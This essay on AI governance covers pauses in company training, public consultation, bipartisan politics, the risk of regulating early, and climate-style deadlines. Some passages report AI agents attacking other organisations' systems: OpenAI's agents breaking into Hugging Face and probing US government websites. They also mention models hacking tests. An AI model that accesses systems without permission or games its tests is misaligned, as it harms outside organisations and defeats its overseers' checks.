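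Security problems explain these decisions better than public opinion does. Each pause followed a specific failure, usually within weeks. The companies stopped the kinds of work where the failures had occurred, such as training with tools and hacking tests, and did nothing about voters' worries over jobs and electricity bills. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which the public has no part in judging.

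News reports give different explanations for the September pause, though both involve models going where they should not have. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, while the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked it to the incident of 20 September.

Public pressure may have played a smaller part. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet. A company that expects hearings and bad headlines has more reason to stop and to announce that it has stopped. But the first formal pressure from Congress came in September, when Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the break-in. OpenAI had already restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

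The break-ins also made the public more worried about AI, according to NDTV Profit. Pauses and public concern therefore rose together partly because they had the same cause, so the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

Employees have a kind of influence that voters lack, because an AI company would find it hard to replace its best researchers. Some employees have tried to use it in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the pace of AI development. The letter is hard to credit with the pauses, since they covered particular risky activities and not the industry's overall pace. Brockman's cancelled donation is a clearer case of employees changing a company leader's behavior, though it concerned his political spending and not OpenAI's models.

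The pauses gained the public little time. Pausing some kinds of training for two weeks can delay a company's next model by about two weeks, or less if its staff use the time for other research, whereas Amodei wants to gain a year or two.

### Asking the public directly

People may answer a poll with opinions they formed in a few seconds, whereas members of a citizens' assembly, who are chosen by lot, have time to learn about an issue and discuss it before recommending policy. Large online consultations reach far more people than assemblies but usually require less of each participant.

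In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. About half of their proposals overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic then trained a test model on the public's version, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, but a small internal team had again written it, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

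In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test ways of consulting the public about AI. It did not follow up the experiment on a large scale. Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, says it never led to anything close to the scale that OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta has gone furthest in getting people to discuss issues with one another. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to talk about bullying in virtual reality. It held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on generative AI questions such as how long chatbots should keep users' data. Landemore wants Meta to turn these one-off pilots into a permanent institution.

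AI companies could consult people quickly if they wanted to. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, asking among other things how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Landemore proposes a much larger consultation through the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. She thinks that within months it could produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and never do. Online discussions would then improve the draft, and national and global citizens' assemblies could replace it if there were time.

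She acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models could distort their answers when summarising them. The Economist compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The companies would also be running a consultation on how they should be governed. A public body could run it instead, as California does with Engaged California, an online platform where residents discuss AI's effects on work. Gardels notes in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* that Tino Cuéllar, a key figure in designing the platform, is now Anthropic's head of global affairs.

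Citizens' assemblies are slower, and at least one on AI came too late to affect the main decision. Belgium held a panel of 60 people over three weekends between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

In Ireland and France, assemblies on other subjects did lead to laws, about two years after they first met. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair first met in October 2016 and recommended the following April that the country legalise abortion. Voters removed the constitutional ban in May 2018, and a law followed in December, 26 months after the first meeting. France's climate convention gave 150 people nine months and a budget of about €5.4 million. They made 149 proposals, and President Macron promised to take up all but three. The resulting law, which many members thought far too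 weak, came 22 months after they first met.

An AI assembly that began in December 2026 would lead to a law in October 2028 at the French pace, or in February 2029 at the Irish pace. Both dates are later than mid-2028, Kokotajlo's April forecast for the arrival of an automated coder. A legislature could save time by drafting a bill while the assembly met. A short online consultation could report its results before late 2027, when Congress's chance to pass AI legislation starts to shrink.

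Speed would not help much if nobody had to respond. The Irish assembly mattered because parliament had agreed in advance to consider its report, and because only a referendum could change Ireland's constitution. Anthropic could make a similar commitment with little effort. Before it next revises Claude's constitution, it could ask the public for proposals and promise to publish its reasons for rejecting any of them.

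## Why might support from across the political spectrum matter?

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers, but they will need Republican votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate or to override a veto. There are also four arguments for involving people from across the political spectrum before a large social change. Laws that both parties support may survive changes of government, people with different politics may notice different harms, people may accept upheaval more readily if they had a say, and compromise may be easier before the issue becomes associated with one party.

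### Would a law backed by both parties last longer?

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive orders are unusually easy to undo, but laws that one party passes alone can also be short-lived. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 without any Republican votes. Less than three years later, a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of its tax credits for clean energy.

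In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied US domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress was more likely to end a programme once the parties' shares of seats had shifted from what they were when it was created. This supports the first argument only indirectly, because the study compares the seats each party held and doesn't examine whether the minority had voted for the programme. Laws that both parties voted for may also last longer simply because their subjects are less contentious.

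The Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance, is the best-known exception. It passed in 2010 with no Republican votes, yet in 2017 a Republican Senate voted 51 to 49 against an attempt to repeal it. By then, repeal would have taken insurance away from millions of people. A law that prevents AI disasters would have no such group to defend it, because people can't tell which accidents it has spared them. Developers would still know what the law costs them, so it would probably need support from both parties more than a health law does. A party may also give up its own law while it is still in power. Democrats ran Colorado both when it passed its broad AI law in 2024 and when it replaced that law in 2026.

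A law's durability matters more when more time is left. If the decisive advance comes in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo forecast in April, Trump will still be president, and a law passed in 2027 would not have to outlast his presidency to matter. If it comes in 2050, the law would first have to survive six presidential elections. People who expect the shortest timelines have the least reason to spend months winning votes that would only make a law last longer.

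### Do politically mixed groups notice more?

Wikipedia provides some good evidence that political variety improves a group's work. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues estimated editors' politics from their past edits and found that articles written by a balanced mix of left and right tended to be of higher quality than articles by like-minded editors. The mixed teams argued more, but the arguments were productive. This finding may not apply to politicians, who lack the shared task and strict rules about sources that Wikipedia's editors have.

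People of different politics seem to worry about different things in AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, cites research on news coverage which found that left-leaning outlets were more likely to stress the risks of facial recognition, and right-leaning ones to warn of abuses by authoritarian governments abroad. In November 2025, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump needed to hear from child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. A group of only left-leaning privacy lawyers might well overlook what a pastor has noticed about teenagers and chatbots. But a Democratic and a Republican lawyer might both overlook it too, so party is a crude measure of how varied a group's perspectives are.

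### Does having a say make people accept the result?

In an experiment that the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, students had to meet a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some could comment only after it was final, and the rest could not comment at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the process was fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it was fairer than the students who never spoke did.

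That result should worry anyone who wants the public to have real influence, because it suggests that an AI company could win some goodwill with a consultation it meant to ignore. But the effect has limits. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they liked it than on how it was made.

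So having a say is unlikely to reconcile people to losing their livelihoods. McGuire, of the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, expects in *The Coming AI Backlash* that arguments about productivity will not placate workers displaced by AI. McGuire wants income support for them and taxes that capture part of the gains. Consultation probably helps more with decisions whose burdens are modest or widely shared, and it probably builds goodwill only among the people it includes. If one party's supporters stayed away, that goodwill would not reach them.

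### Four state cases from before ChatGPT

Once parties take sides on an issue, many of their supporters follow. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated this in *Party over Policy* (2003). Students judged a welfare proposal by its contents when he didn't say who backed it, but once he told them which party did, they mostly sided with their own party, even when liberals had to support harsh cuts or conservatives generous benefits. John Bullock found a weaker effect in 2011. People who knew enough about a policy's contents gave them at least as much weight as the parties' positions. Few voters know much about what is in an AI bill, which suggests that party positions could strongly influence their views.

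Jacobson and colleagues studied how the parties began to take sides on AI. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%. The researchers also examined the testimony, debates and votes behind four AI regulations that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

About 65% of the legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than not too difficult to address. The parties differed more over what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight or leaving the matter to industry.

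Only about 43 Democrats took part, so chance alone could move their percentages by up to 15 points in either direction. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. No legislators from California or Texas took part.

Democrats in the survey were far more likely than Republicans to think the risks outweighed the benefits for police use of AI (51% against 18%) and for autonomous weapons (65% against 29%). The parties hardly differed on personalised recommendations or self-driving cars. On these questions Republicans mostly saw less danger than Democrats did, which gives little support to the idea that each party notices harms the other misses.

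The case studies explain more about how a split begins. Illinois counts as one case but passed two measures.

| State and year | Subject | What the law did | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that assesses defendants before trial | Opened its documents and data to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | AI that reviews job interviews on video | Required employers to notify applicants and get their consent | Both parties in favour |
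| Illinois, 2021 | The same | Required some employers to report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | AI in insurance pricing | Required insurers to test for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | Paused purchases by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers of partisanship: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the issue falls into.

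Idaho's legislators redefined the problem. Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and an opponent denied this. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias but kept public access, and everyone voted for the revised bill.

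In Illinois, support for rules on AI in hiring depended on what the rules required. A requirement to tell applicants that AI would review their interviews was uncontroversial. Two years later, a requirement to report applicants' race lost some Republican votes, although it came with no enforcement. Some opponents thought even this would burden small businesses too much.

The people who testified in Colorado may also have influenced the votes. In 2021 insurers and business groups opposed civil rights and consumer organisations, and no academics testified. In 2022 six academics supported limits on facial recognition, while only two witnesses opposed them. Legislators from both parties had said in the survey that they would listen to academics on ethical and social questions.

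Supporters can also move a bill from one field of policy to another, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Crime divides the parties, so a civil liberties advocate in Idaho helped the bill by describing a lawsuit over software the state had used in Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested once it seemed to be about governments relying on algorithms. The vote was unanimous partly because the bill also had help from a trade group of bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail and wanted to protect their industry from AI.

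None of these cases isolates a single trigger. Colorado's 2022 law differed from its 2021 law in subject, witnesses and policy tool, and it restricted public bodies instead of companies. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that passed, so they would have missed any that failed because of a party split.

They conclude that bipartisan action became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party or the other, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. Illinois fits this account. Colorado moved in the opposite direction, from a party-line vote in 2021 to a mixed one in 2022. Legislators passed all of these laws before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so newer evidence is needed to tell whether the trend has continued.

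### The split in Congress and among voters

In 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. Agreement has since become harder to find. Before the 2026 midterms, the Washington news site NOTUS classified the views on AI of 256 members of Congress, using their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, while nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the opposite view.

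The reporter who made the tally acknowledged that it was subjective. It covers less than half of Congress, and members who have said nothing about AI may be less divided. When she emailed every member to check her labels, a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", many after anxious messages from their staff. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its boss was very positive rather than mixed. Democrats had not fully committed to being critical of AI, which leaves some room to bargain.

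Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, blames the split partly on Trump's early decision to leave AI companies alone. Research on earlier presidents makes this plausible. The political scientist Frances Lee found in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators divided more along party lines when a president took up an issue, even one with little connection to ideology. A president who wanted an AI law could therefore make the other party less willing to vote for it.

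Voters are also divided, but less neatly. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that attitudes to data centres became more negative and more polarized in the six months to July. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* gives the party figures. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, survey researchers describe a poll of 1,000 adults in August, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll published in October.

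| Poll, 2026 | Where the data centre would be | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POLITICO, July | Within 3 miles | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) |
| Talking Points Memo, August | In their community | 76% | 52% |
| CNBC, October | Nearby | 80% | 40% (MAGA supporters only) |

Democrats were much more opposed in each poll, but even among MAGA supporters, Trump's most loyal followers, more people opposed a nearby data centre than supported one. But about 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% preferred a pause. A campaign that recruits Republicans against data centres can't assume they would also support a halt to AI development.

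The issue also didn't make many Republicans change sides. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), only 6% of self-described Republicans voted for a Democrat for the House. If about half of Republicans opposed data centres, then almost nine in ten of those opponents must have stayed with their party, even if every defector was an opponent. This calculation leaves out anyone who stopped identifying as a Republican before voting.

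In the August poll, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The researchers say a link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but this does not establish which attitude came first. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which released the poll, has a stake in that conclusion.

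### Bannon and Rice sign the same statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry also signed.

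Few political demands have the support of both Bannon and Rice. The statement is far stricter than anything Congress has passed, which is evidence that broad coalitions can agree on more than mild aims. But it is only one sentence long, and it leaves open who would enforce the ban, what counts as superintelligence and how to measure public support. The best-known sponsors of a 2026 bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders and Casar, were both on the left.

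Populists of both parties have worked together most successfully against a common threat. When Republicans tried again in November 2025 to override state AI laws, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican and former Trump ally, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, opposed the override because he thought the AI industry controlled the White House. They could both vote against it without agreeing on how states should regulate AI.

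The political scientist Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, argues that AI divides the elites within each party. He puts Republicans such as Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley in one camp of critics, and Sanders and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, in another. Both camps attack the power of technology companies, but Khan tried to stop mergers, while Hawley wants to change the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The categories are loose, since Saunders lists Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats even though a pro-AI super PAC spent millions to defeat him.

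Saunders also disagrees with the usual account of how parties divide, in which leaders take a position and voters follow. He thinks parties divide at least as much because voters choose the party that already fits their views. Recent events support both accounts. Magaziner describes Trump changing Congress's position, whereas on data centres voters changed the candidates' positions. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts between 2024 and 2026. It found that both parties' comments about data centres went from mostly positive to significantly negative, and that Republicans became the more negative despite Trump's support for the industry.

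### Can one party do it alone?

A party closely identified with an issue has a reason to act on it, because its voters expect results. Colorado's 2021 insurance law passed without Republican support, and Democrats control the governments of California and New York, which passed two of the strictest laws on frontier models. Waiting for Republican support would have delayed or weakened at least some of these measures. A broad coalition may add little in a state that one party firmly controls.

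In Washington, a party rarely has that much control. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee found that most laws Congress passes still have substantial support from both parties, and that majorities often fail to enact their programmes without it. Democrats cannot hold the presidency before January 2029, and even then they would probably need Republican votes in the Senate. Anyone who thinks a federal law must come sooner has to win over some Republicans, whatever the merits of one party owning the issue.

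Competition between parties can also change policy when agreement does not. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, generally supported data centres until his Republican opponent accused him of being too favourable to technology firms. He then signed an executive order with new rules for data centres. The two parties were competing for the same angry voters, and policy changed within one campaign without the candidates having to negotiate.

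When both parties take the same position, neither may be able to claim the issue as its own. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that they could not stand out because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Another possible explanation is that Democrats bought those ads mainly in difficult races. In either case, the finding gives the party little electoral reason to keep the issue to itself.

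### Weak laws and quiet ones

A good deal of evidence from the state cases supports critics of broad coalitions. Jacobson and colleagues call light measures such as notifying people the "lowest common denominator", and warn that agreement on them may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican may vote for notification to head off stricter rules, while a Democrat may vote for it as a first step towards them. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, feared that notification could even give employers cover to use discriminatory AI. Such a law could leave the public worse off than before if legislators then considered the problem solved.

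Colorado's facial recognition law is the main exception among the four cases. It stopped police and schools from acquiring new systems while a working group wrote rules, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance law voted for it. But it restricted public bodies, and the only company that testified against it had little lobbying experience, while OpenAI and Google have plenty. A broad coalition for strict rules on frontier developers would therefore be harder to build than Colorado's was, and it might have to offer those developers a concession, as the FRONTIER Act does by limiting state laws.

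Some advocates would rather avoid public campaigns. The commentators Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon popularised the term "Secret Congress" in 2021 for the idea that Congress gets more done on subjects few people are watching, because neither party gains much by blocking the other. Illinois's 2019 bill passed its House committee without debate or witnesses. On this view, a campaign that makes AI more important to voters may prevent an agreement.

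In spring 2026, AI still seemed a quiet enough political issue for this approach. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% named AI or data centres, with little difference between the parties, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. By autumn, voters in dozens of places were deciding on data centres, and super PACs had spent more than $100 million. Few members of Congress can still treat AI as an obscure subject. McGuire predicts that it will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, though he may be wrong, since only 3% of voters in an October NBC poll put AI data centres first.

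Individual measures can still go largely unnoticed by the public. Export controls in an annual defence bill attract much less attention than a bill to ban superintelligence, and funding for research into monitoring chips would too. But lobbyists read these bills even when voters do not, so a quiet process suits measures that the AI companies support or barely notice. The companies would fight a licensing system or a limit on training. To pass either, legislators would need a reason to defy some of the richest companies in the world, and public pressure is the most obvious one.

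## What is lost by acting too early, or by saying that time is short?

Public pressure can push legislators into a bad law as well as a good one, especially if campaigners have told them they have only a year to act. If the year then passes without a disaster, fewer people may believe the next warning.

### The case for waiting

Legislators who regulate a young technology have to guess how it will develop, and they can easily guess wrong, as the EU did when it proposed an AI Act with no rules for general-purpose models. A rule based on a wrong guess can miss the real danger and still block valuable uses of AI. If a licensing rule delays an AI system that would have helped to find a new antibiotic, some patients will die without knowing that the rule delayed a drug they needed, so they won't complain to their representatives.

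Rules can also favour large firms, because a small company may have to spend as much on compliance as a big one. In a 2011 survey for CropLife, an industry group, large seed companies reported spending an average of $136 million to bring a new genetically modified trait to market, including about $35 million on meeting regulations. The industry had a reason to stress this cost, but few universities or small breeders could afford that much. AI laws can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. If a law has no such exemption, firms that have already paid to comply may defend it because it keeps out new rivals, which would make it harder to repeal.

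Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that a law against future dangers is likely to be unpopular, because companies feel its costs as soon as it takes effect, while its benefits come years later and may go unnoticed. The fight over such a law also brings its opponents together, and they will already know each other when the next bill comes up. Leicht thought this had happened in California with SB 1047. He would have preferred campaigners to use the attention that followed ChatGPT to build up the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models. The institutes met little resistance, and he expected legislators to trust their advice once the dangers became more concrete.

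Leicht's advice about institutions has held up fairly well. The UK's institute now produces some of the best public evidence on what models can do. The American one survived the change of president, although the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name. He was too pessimistic about laws, at least in California, which passed the milder SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Founding an institute is itself a form of early action, so his argument supports delaying binding rules but not inaction.

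### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought that people who must decide in ignorance should expect to be wrong, and should choose options that let them discover a mistake quickly and correct it easily. He did not conclude from his dilemma that governments should wait.

Whether to introduce a rule early depends on how quickly it can be repealed and how much damage it might prevent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule reduces benefits to society by 10 units a year, and everyone will know after one year whether it is needed. There is a 20% chance that it is, in which case a year without it does 100 units of damage. Introducing the rule now therefore prevents 20 units of damage on average (0.2 × 100). If the legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule after a year, starting early reduces benefits by only 10 units, so it is worthwhile. If repeal takes ten years, starting early reduces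 benefits by 82 units on average (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10), so it is better to wait. But if a year without a necessary rule does 1,000 units of damage, starting early prevents 200 units on average and is worthwhile even if repeal takes ten years. Barnett's case for early action depends on losses of this size.

A decision to do nothing must also be judged by whether it can be reversed. A government that lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model cannot undo the release, but one that makes the company wait six months can still allow it later. Collingridge's remedy therefore favours the delay in this case. It counts against a permanent ban, or a large new agency whose staff would resist its abolition.

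So far, governments have found it easy to undo AI rules. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Colorado replaced its law, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses. An early AI law is therefore less likely to stay in force long after it has proved mistaken, but a good one might not last either.

### Gene splicing and modified crops

Genetics offers one example of early rules that officials soon relaxed and one of rules that lasted for decades.

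In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. As further research suggested the dangers were smaller than feared, the agency began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

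The agency could change the guidelines quickly because they were conditions for receiving its money. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had passed one, scientists might have had to wait for another act of Congress to bring the rules in line with the evidence.

The EU's rules on genetically modified crops date from 1990. In 1998 the EU authorised an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which is still the only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially. Several governments then blocked new approvals until 2004. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which can make much smaller changes. The European Commission proposed lighter rules for many of these plants in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December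 2025.

Europe's rules on genetically modified crops partly show the risk of writing technical categories into legislation that many governments must agree to change. But the rules also lasted because many Europeans wanted them. Shoppers gained little from modified maize, whereas diabetics had an obvious use for insulin made with modified bacteria. A quick procedure for changing the rules would not have removed public opposition to the crops.

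An AI regulator would probably need a law that lets it raise or lower its thresholds without going back to the legislature. It couldn't simply copy the 1976 DNA guidelines, because AI companies don't depend on public grants. It would also face lobbying to loosen rules that were still necessary. The DNA case is little help in resisting such lobbying, because the evidence there did become more reassuring.

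### When a predicted disaster does not happen

A warning can be reasonable even if the disaster it describes is unlikely. But if the chance is 5%, the disaster will not happen after about 19 of every 20 such warnings, so an honest forecaster can seem to be raising false alarms and lose people's trust.

Tornado warnings provide some evidence that false alarms do harm. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had received more false alarms, other things being equal. The likely reason is that people there had become slower to take shelter.

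Leicht thinks something similar has already happened with AI. To make the risk easy to picture, campaigners told policymakers that AI might help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Some policymakers came away thinking the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the models of the time added little risk, the campaigners lost credibility. Policy organisations usually say that a given disaster is unlikely but worth preparing for, but in Leicht's experience "dire scenarios stick" after short meetings and press coverage, while the qualifications get lost.

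The worry about false alarms was reasonable in 2023, when many leading researchers and executives signed statements about the risk of extinction. If AI had then improved slowly, the public might have seen several years of useful products and ordinary harms but no catastrophe. Politicians who had taken up the issue would have looked foolish just as the technology was becoming dangerous. But even slow progress would probably have kept AI in the news and caused enough accidents to stop people from dismissing the concern.

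The incidents of 2026 weakened the objection that campaigners wanted to regulate imaginary technology. In December 2024, Leicht wrote that models that could assist large cyberattacks, and systems that could deceive or escape their users, did not yet exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so people who had warned about such systems can now cite a real case.

The same incidents also support part of Leicht's case. He expected medium-sized harms to raise awareness before the worst dangers arrived, and these incidents did so without causing much damage. But they have not yet led to a federal law, and waiting for clear evidence only works if a government acts on it. Leicht also accepts that his argument is less persuasive if AI's dangers increase in sudden jumps, because there may then be no useful warning.

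New warnings can still prove wrong, even after the break-ins. Those incidents showed that AI agents can attack other organisations' computers without permission, but not whether agents could take over the internet within a year or whether Congress will run out of time in 2027. If a prominent date passes without the predicted event, opponents of regulation will probably quote the prediction for years, whatever probability the speaker gave it.

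### What happened to climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have much more experience with deadlines. In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement for the UN, and six other prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to get on track. The legal scholar Jesse Reynolds checked their targets three years later in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020).

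| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities bring 3% of buildings to zero or near-zero emissions each year | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | About $255 billion (2019) |

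Emissions did fall in 2020, as the essay had called for, but only because of the pandemic. Reynolds argues that missed deadlines make supporters despair, because trying seems pointless once it is too late, and give opponents something to use against campaigners. He expects the damage to be worse if they then announce a new deadline.

But he groups together two different kinds of failure. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he was wrong. Figueres and her colleagues said what governments needed to do by 2020 to keep the Paris temperature goals within reach. Governments didn't do it, but that doesn't show the advice was mistaken. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme said that warming would very likely pass 1.5°C, the more ambitious of those goals, within a decade.

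*Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026, gave Europe until the end of the summer to turn its AI policy around or become irrelevant within a few years. Anyone who took that deadline literally would now have no reason to try to change the policy.

Deadlines can also become more definite as people repeat them. In 2018 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimated that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Headlines turned the early end of that range into "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, objected that this suggests sudden disaster once the date passes, when most of the damage from climate change is gradual. They also feared that governments would look for ways to extend the deadline, for example by reflecting sunlight to hold temperatures down while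 emissions continued. A company facing a fixed date for AI safety tests might likewise choose tests it could finish in time over those that would find the most serious faults.

### Do deadlines move people to act?

Experiments give only limited support to the fear that deadlines make people give up. *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, from the University of Central Florida, describes a test on more than 1,000 people from an online panel. Those who read a news article with a 12-year deadline saw climate change as a greater threat and were more likely to want the government to prioritize it. They were also more confident that they and others could do something about it. But an article rejecting the idea of a deadline increased that confidence too, so campaigners may not need a deadline to build it.

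The wording of a deadline also matters. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* describes a field study of about 20,000 online news readers. Half saw a headline about a drought expected "by 2030", and half saw one about a drought expected within seven years. The second drew 25% more engagement, although both gave the same date. In another study by the same researchers, people were more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they read how much time was left. However, a click is a small commitment, and neither result shows whether people stay interested after the deadline passes.

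*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 kinds of message among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other kind. But they did not noticeably change beliefs or support for climate policy, and they seemed to reduce how much people worked on a tedious task that paid for real trees. Some of the researchers suggested in Scientific American that individual effort might seem futile to people who have just read how large the problem is. Another part of the explanation may be that people ran out of time or patience, because the messages that reduced tree planting also took longest to get through.

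Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support more than the other exercises did, but only by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Receiving a letter from the future may do less. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 US parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, in some cases written as if by their own child. The letters made parents more concerned for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations.

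The closest test on AI is also discouraging for campaigners. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to threaten many jobs, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable.

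That experiment had roughly 600 people in each group, so it could have missed effects as small as the two or three points in the 63-country study. Menon and Zhang ran it in March 2024, when 2026 may have sounded absurd, and they asked about jobs, not about AI systems escaping control. Someone who has since read about the Hugging Face attack might respond differently to a date.

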